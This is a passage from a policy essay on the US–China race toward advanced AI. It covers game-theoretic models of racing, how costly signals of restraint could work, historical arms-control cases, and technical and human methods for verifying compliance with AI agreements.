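Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other, so information only helps them compete. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond, so information also helps them enforce restraint. Two governments with no agreement might therefore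 be right to keep some of their progress secret, but under an agreement they would need to see much more of each other's work.

Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop can also keep a race going. *Racing to Ruin*, a separate paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that each suspect the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. But even companies that know each other to be rational can go too far. At the upper limit, each behaves as if it keeps expecting its rival to stop soon, so it continues in the hope of having the market to itself.

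### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, but American companies compete with each other to develop AI. More competitors usually increase the risk. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, it rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every scientific field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. One company that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow this race at all,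 since it audits safety without limiting speed. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, because the 75 per cent is an input borrowed from the AI Futures Project. They still suggest that a government worried about a foreign rival may have more to gain from governing competition at home than a two-country game implies.

RAND's model also fixes the loser's share of the prize, although a fast follower can increase its share by copying the winner. If arriving second were worth 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 4, and even c = 10 would produce a trust dilemma with a threshold of 60 per cent. If a state did better by arriving second and letting its rival pay for the research, it would have no reason to race.

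Copying also affects how long a leader can safely wait. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of 6. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Catch-up time also shrinks during a pause if both countries keep adding chips, because a country that broke the agreement could then advance faster. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, and voluntary restraint stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, which may be sooner than a treaty is supposed to end.

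The models mostly assume that both countries agree about the danger. Suppose American officials put c at 25 while Chinese officials put it at 10. If g is 16, China will accelerate whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will accelerate too. The same thing happens if Chinese officials also put c at 25 but American officials wrongly believe the Chinese figure is 10. A government therefore needs to know both what its rival is building and how dangerous the rival thinks AI is.

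Nobody can measure these payoffs. The expected loss from haste, c, is the extra chance of catastrophe multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 500, five times the value of arriving first, then c is 10 when haste adds 2 percentage points of risk, 25 when it adds 5, and 40 when it adds 8. The difference between 2 and 5 points can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and experts disagree by far more than that.

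An official who believes that c is between 25 and 40 can still use the thresholds. On RAND's assumption that either country's haste brings the full cost, restraint is better if the chance that the rival is racing is below 36 per cent, and racing is better if it is above 60 per cent. Between those figures, the choice depends on a more exact value of c. If only the winner's haste matters, the uncertain range runs from 15 to 75 per cent. If each country's haste adds its own danger, restraint is better whatever the chance that the rival is racing. The official may therefore learn more by asking how a catastrophe would come about than by trying to refine the estimated chance that China is racing from 30 to 40 per cent.

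## Can a rival's restraint be signalled and verified?

A government that is not racing wants its rival to know this, because a rival that is confident enough of it will often do better by holding back too. But a government that is racing also wants to seem to be holding back. If Beijing announced that it had no plans to build superintelligence, Washington would learn almost nothing, because Beijing could easily say so whether or not it was true.

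A rival can learn more from costly signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment they would be punished for breaking, usually by voters. A law limiting AI training would tie an American president's hands, at least until Congress changed it. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so they would probably have to rely more on sunk costs.

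To be credible, a signal must also require a hostile state to give up more than a peaceful one would. A new $10 billion safety ministry would cost Beijing the same whatever its aims, but giving up large training runs would be a much greater loss if Beijing was trying to reach superintelligence first.

### How far a signal should move an estimate

Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing, and Beijing then makes a friendly statement. If Beijing would be equally likely to make that statement whether or not it was racing, the officials' estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

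Suppose Beijing takes a step that 80 per cent of non-racers would take but only 20 per cent of racers would. In 100 hypothetical cases, China is racing in 50 and takes the step in 10 of those. It also takes the step in 40 of the 50 cases in which it is not racing. China is therefore racing in only 10 of the 50 cases in which it takes the step, so the estimated chance that it is racing should fall from 50 to 20 per cent. That is below the 36 per cent at which racing becomes the better choice in one example based on RAND's model. If Beijing had the chance to take the step and did not, the estimate should rise to 80 per cent.

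A second step of the same kind would bring the estimate down to about 6 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. A racer willing to fake one step is probably willing to fake another. Racers will also fake a step more often once they know the other side trusts it. If 60 per cent of racers took a step, that step alone would lower the estimate only from 50 to 43 per cent.

Officials have no sample of racing superpowers from which to measure these percentages, so they have to estimate them by asking how much each kind of state would lose by taking the step.

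### How large the first step should be

Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models two states that interact twice, usually over something small and then over something larger. Each state knows its own aims but not the other's. If the first step is too small, a hostile state will cooperate so that it can exploit its partner later. If the step is too large, a frightened but peaceful state won't risk cooperating. Pessimists call the difficulty of choosing the right size the Goldilocks problem. Kydd shows that there is always a range of intermediate sizes at which only peaceful states cooperate, however little they trust each other at the start.

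*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives payoffs from which the range can be calculated. A peaceful state gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for exploiting the other state, and a hostile state gets the reverse. Either type gets 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if it alone cooperates. In the first meeting, these payoffs are multiplied by that meeting's relative importance.

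Suppose each state sees a 20 per cent chance that the other is peaceful. By cooperating at the first meeting, either kind of state gains an average of 0.4 at the second (20 per cent of 2). A hostile state that fakes cooperation loses an amount equal to the first meeting's importance relative to the second, so it will fake unless the first is at least 40 per cent as important. A peaceful state loses on average only 0.6 times that amount, so it will cooperate until the first meeting is about 67 per cent as important. Cooperation therefore works as a signal when the first meeting is between 40 and 67 per cent as important as the second.

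If trust is only 10 per cent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent. It still exists, as Kydd says, but a government would be lucky to find it, because nobody can judge to within five percentage points how important a data-centre visit is compared with the race to superintelligence.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play this game for small sums of money. Cooperation was better evidence that a player was peaceful when the first round was worth more. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, but nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Peaceful pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Even at those stakes, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs ended in conflict when players knew there was only a one-in-three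 chance that their partner was peaceful. The players had simple rules and exact odds, so governments might well do worse.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to build trust in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites its rival to respond in whatever way it likes. The government keeps making small concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, and makes larger ones if it does. Meanwhile it keeps enough force to retaliate. Announcing a concession in advance makes it harder for a suspicious rival to explain it away. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such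 tests.

### Gorbachev's signals

Mikhail Gorbachev's first signal of restraint was to stop Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invite the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after about 18 months. The signal was weak because the Soviet Union could end the pause at any time, so even an aggressive government would have risked little by offering it.

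Gorbachev's later steps would have hurt an aggressor's plans much more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them to the United States' 846. Moscow also let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

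Kydd (2000) uses Gorbachev's policy to show how costly signals can reassure a rival, and *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) also describes the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. The timing makes it hard to say how much the signals achieved. Reagan had changed his mind about Soviet intentions months before Gorbachev's troop cuts, partly because he liked Gorbachev, and the cuts did not immediately persuade the doubters. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new president's national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance.

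### The pessimists' answer

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's political system nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the article, applies this argument to the two countries. Great powers rarely make deep cuts in their arms, because cuts leave them vulnerable and can look like weakness. They can join institutions and then break the rules. Aggressive states pretend to be peaceful, and peaceful ones may act tough to deter attack. Even a correct reading of a rival's intentions may not last, because its plans can change. Rosato has since argued that the superpowers still mistrusted each other when the Cold War ended.

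Rosato is right that no signal can guarantee future intentions, but a government does not need certainty to change its policy. In the example above, a fall in the probability of a race from 50 to 20 per cent was enough to change the best policy.

Some signals are also harder to reverse. A Soviet leader who wanted the INF missiles back would have had to build new ones, which would have taken time, and the United States might have noticed. AI offers fewer signals like this, because a company that caps a training run still has its chips and can start a larger run the next day. Most promises of restraint in AI therefore resemble Gorbachev's test moratorium in being easy to reverse.

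### What could serve as a costly signal in AI

| Signal | What it would cost a racer | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening data centres to inspection | It would have to stop forbidden work there or move it to a hidden site | Details of power, cooling and security that would help a saboteur, and possibly models and training methods |
| Publishing safety tests | Some staff time and delay | What its models can do, including dangerous abilities that others might copy |
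| Capping a training run | Speed, if it kept to the cap | Few secrets, but a rival that cheated could overtake it |
| Relaxing a chip control | Part of its lead over the rival | Few secrets, but the rival could use the chips for weapons or for its next model |

Safety tests are the weakest signal of the four, because a racer could also publish them and choose the ones that made its models look good. They are still useful for safety. A racer would give up a great deal by obeying a cap, but until someone can check that it does, it can announce one as easily as it can make any other statement.

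Opening data centres to inspectors would be the most informative signal, provided that the inspectors saw most of the country's computing power. Otherwise, a country that was racing could easily open one showpiece site and do its secret work in another.

Only Washington can signal restraint on a large scale by relaxing chip controls. The signal should be convincing, since a country trying to win the AI race would not want to strengthen its rival. But Beijing could attribute a step like the H200 sales to commercial motives. Relaxing controls is also risky, because Washington can't easily take back chips it has let China buy.

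Washington could reduce that risk by licensing a fixed number of chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, and stopping if the inspectors lose access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues similarly suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries if they could check how exported chips are used.

### Counting chips and sites

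Verification checks what a rival is doing, so it relies less on judging the rival's character. Baker and colleagues divide it into confirming that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and making sure that the country is not doing other large-scale computing in secret. The second task is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a country can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that no team anywhere is developing one.

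Counting chips helps verify a rival's restraint because the supply is limited. The more of a country's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer it has left for a secret project. Governments already have sales records, export licences and satellite pictures of large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because rogue data centres would be difficult to find.

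Nobody has a complete international register of AI chips. To build one, governments would have to record each new chip as it left the factory, track any resale, and trace the chips that companies have already sold or smuggled. They would also need access to Chinese factories, since Huawei's domestic sales never pass through a foreign customs office.

Even a very accurate count could miss a dangerous number of chips. If a country had 2 million chips and inspectors accounted for 98 per cent of them, 40,000 would be missing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of chips for several months, so the missing chips could support a serious project. They would be a small fraction of what the country could use openly, but better algorithms might make up for that. If engineers halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, work that takes 40,000 chips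 today would take 5,000 in three years.

A developer might also spread its training across many small sites, or use powerful gaming chips that a register doesn't cover. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training will work almost as well as training in one place, so they want checks on small data centres too.

### Checking how chips are used

Some leading AI chips already have a security feature called confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can produce evidence of which program ran. Inspectors could use this evidence to check a declared training run. But Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably get round the feature today. Building a better version into new chips would take years, and a suspicious government could not examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

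Inspectors could instead attach devices to existing equipment. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and a power meter would show whether a data centre was doing more work than its operator had declared. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install devices like these after several months of focused work. Making them trustworthy could take much longer. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in analysing the recordings and in stopping a host from tampering with the equipment.

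The harder problem is to check a model without stealing it. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre, as it works, produce a short digital fingerprint of the code and data it uses. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the code or data, but it would no longer match if the owner later substituted different files. The owner would then send the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together, though nobody has built one. Computers there would confirm that the files match the fingerprint and run the other side's secret tests on them. Each government would learn only whether the work followed the rules.

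A cruder approach is to make forbidden work impractical. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let inspectors limit how quickly chips exchange data. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections could block training while leaving existing services running.

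Power monitoring would miss some of the most important work. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like serving customers. AI agents that design the next model can also run on ordinary computing services. A power meter could not distinguish them from agents writing office software, so a government might have to read their work to tell the difference. A rule against automated AI research would therefore need much more intrusive checks than a limit on giant training runs.

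In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. The official talks of 2026 have not produced a joint programme to build the verification equipment.

### Inspectors, whistle-blowers and spies

Governments could use inspectors and whistle-blowers to verify restraint sooner than they could use new hardware. Nuclear inspectors already combine site visits with round-the-clock surveillance equipment, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of their methods might suit AI. Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programmes simple enough to start now. An agreement would still need to specify which sites inspectors could enter, whom they could interview in private, and how whistle-blowers would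 be protected.

Large projects ought to be hard to keep secret. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99 per cent. But the Soviet Union hid the true size of its huge biological weapons programme for years. In a police state, employees may not act independently, because fear can silence everyone at once. A small, loyal team helped by AI agents would also have fewer people who could report a violation.

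Even without a treaty, national intelligence agencies can use satellites, informers and intercepted messages to look for sites that a rival has not declared. This makes lying about data centres risky, but Harack and colleagues doubt that spying alone could provide a reliable, continuous view of what a rival computes. Intelligence is also hard to use in public. Washington might have to reveal its source to convince other countries that China had a secret project, and Beijing could then cut off that source.

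Several imperfect methods can work well together. If four independent methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, a cheat would have only about a 6 per cent chance of escaping all of them. But the methods are not fully independent. A data centre built with unregistered chips would have no network tap, power meter or visiting inspectors, so only an employee or a spy would be likely to expose it. Detection must also come in time. If the combined methods had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret project each month, they would have a 74 per cent chance of exposing it within six months, which might be too late if AI was improving itself quickly.

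### When inspection gives away too much

Verification faces a strategic problem as well as technical limits. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could look more closely.

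Iraq shows how dangerous the trade-off can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

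The same mistake is possible with AI. In the earlier example, China's refusal to take a step raised the estimated probability that it was racing from 50 to 80 per cent, assuming that only 20 per cent of non-racers would refuse. If the step would expose so many secrets that 70 per cent of non-racers would refuse, the estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so governments would have needed inspectors to verify a limit. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of military supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

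AI is much more like aircraft than battleships, in that inspections could expose valuable secrets. Chinese officials may not want to show how few advanced chips they have, or how many their companies smuggled in. American companies have more to lose from theft, since a spy who copied a leading model could erase a lead that took years to build. Both countries' armed forces would worry about revealing where their chips are.

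In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine how the overlap between civilian and military uses of a technology affects arms control. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" where military and civilian systems look alike and are closely connected, so monitoring one exposes the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. That could help with rules on weapons, but it would do little about a race to superintelligence, because the danger comes from the general-purpose model itself, whoever uses it.

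The INF Treaty suggests a more promising approach. In the early 1980s Washington demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would detect enough. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

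The neutral data centre would apply the same principle to AI by revealing only the answer to a narrow question. Governments could make inspections safer by keeping military computers out of the buildings that inspectors visit. A third country could run the checks, but each side would have to believe that the other had not planted spies among the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq.

Both governments can start work on verification before there is a treaty. Washington could fit trial monitoring devices in an American data centre, invite Chinese engineers to look for flaws in a spare set, and publish the designs. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in experiments that signals with "reducible costs", which a state pays in advance but can partly recover later, can be credible even when the costs are low. Monitoring equipment roughly fits this description, because a state recovers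 what it spent only if the two countries later reach an agreement. A government that intended to race could buy the equipment for show, so the purchase would be only modest evidence of restraint, but the engineers would also learn which devices work.
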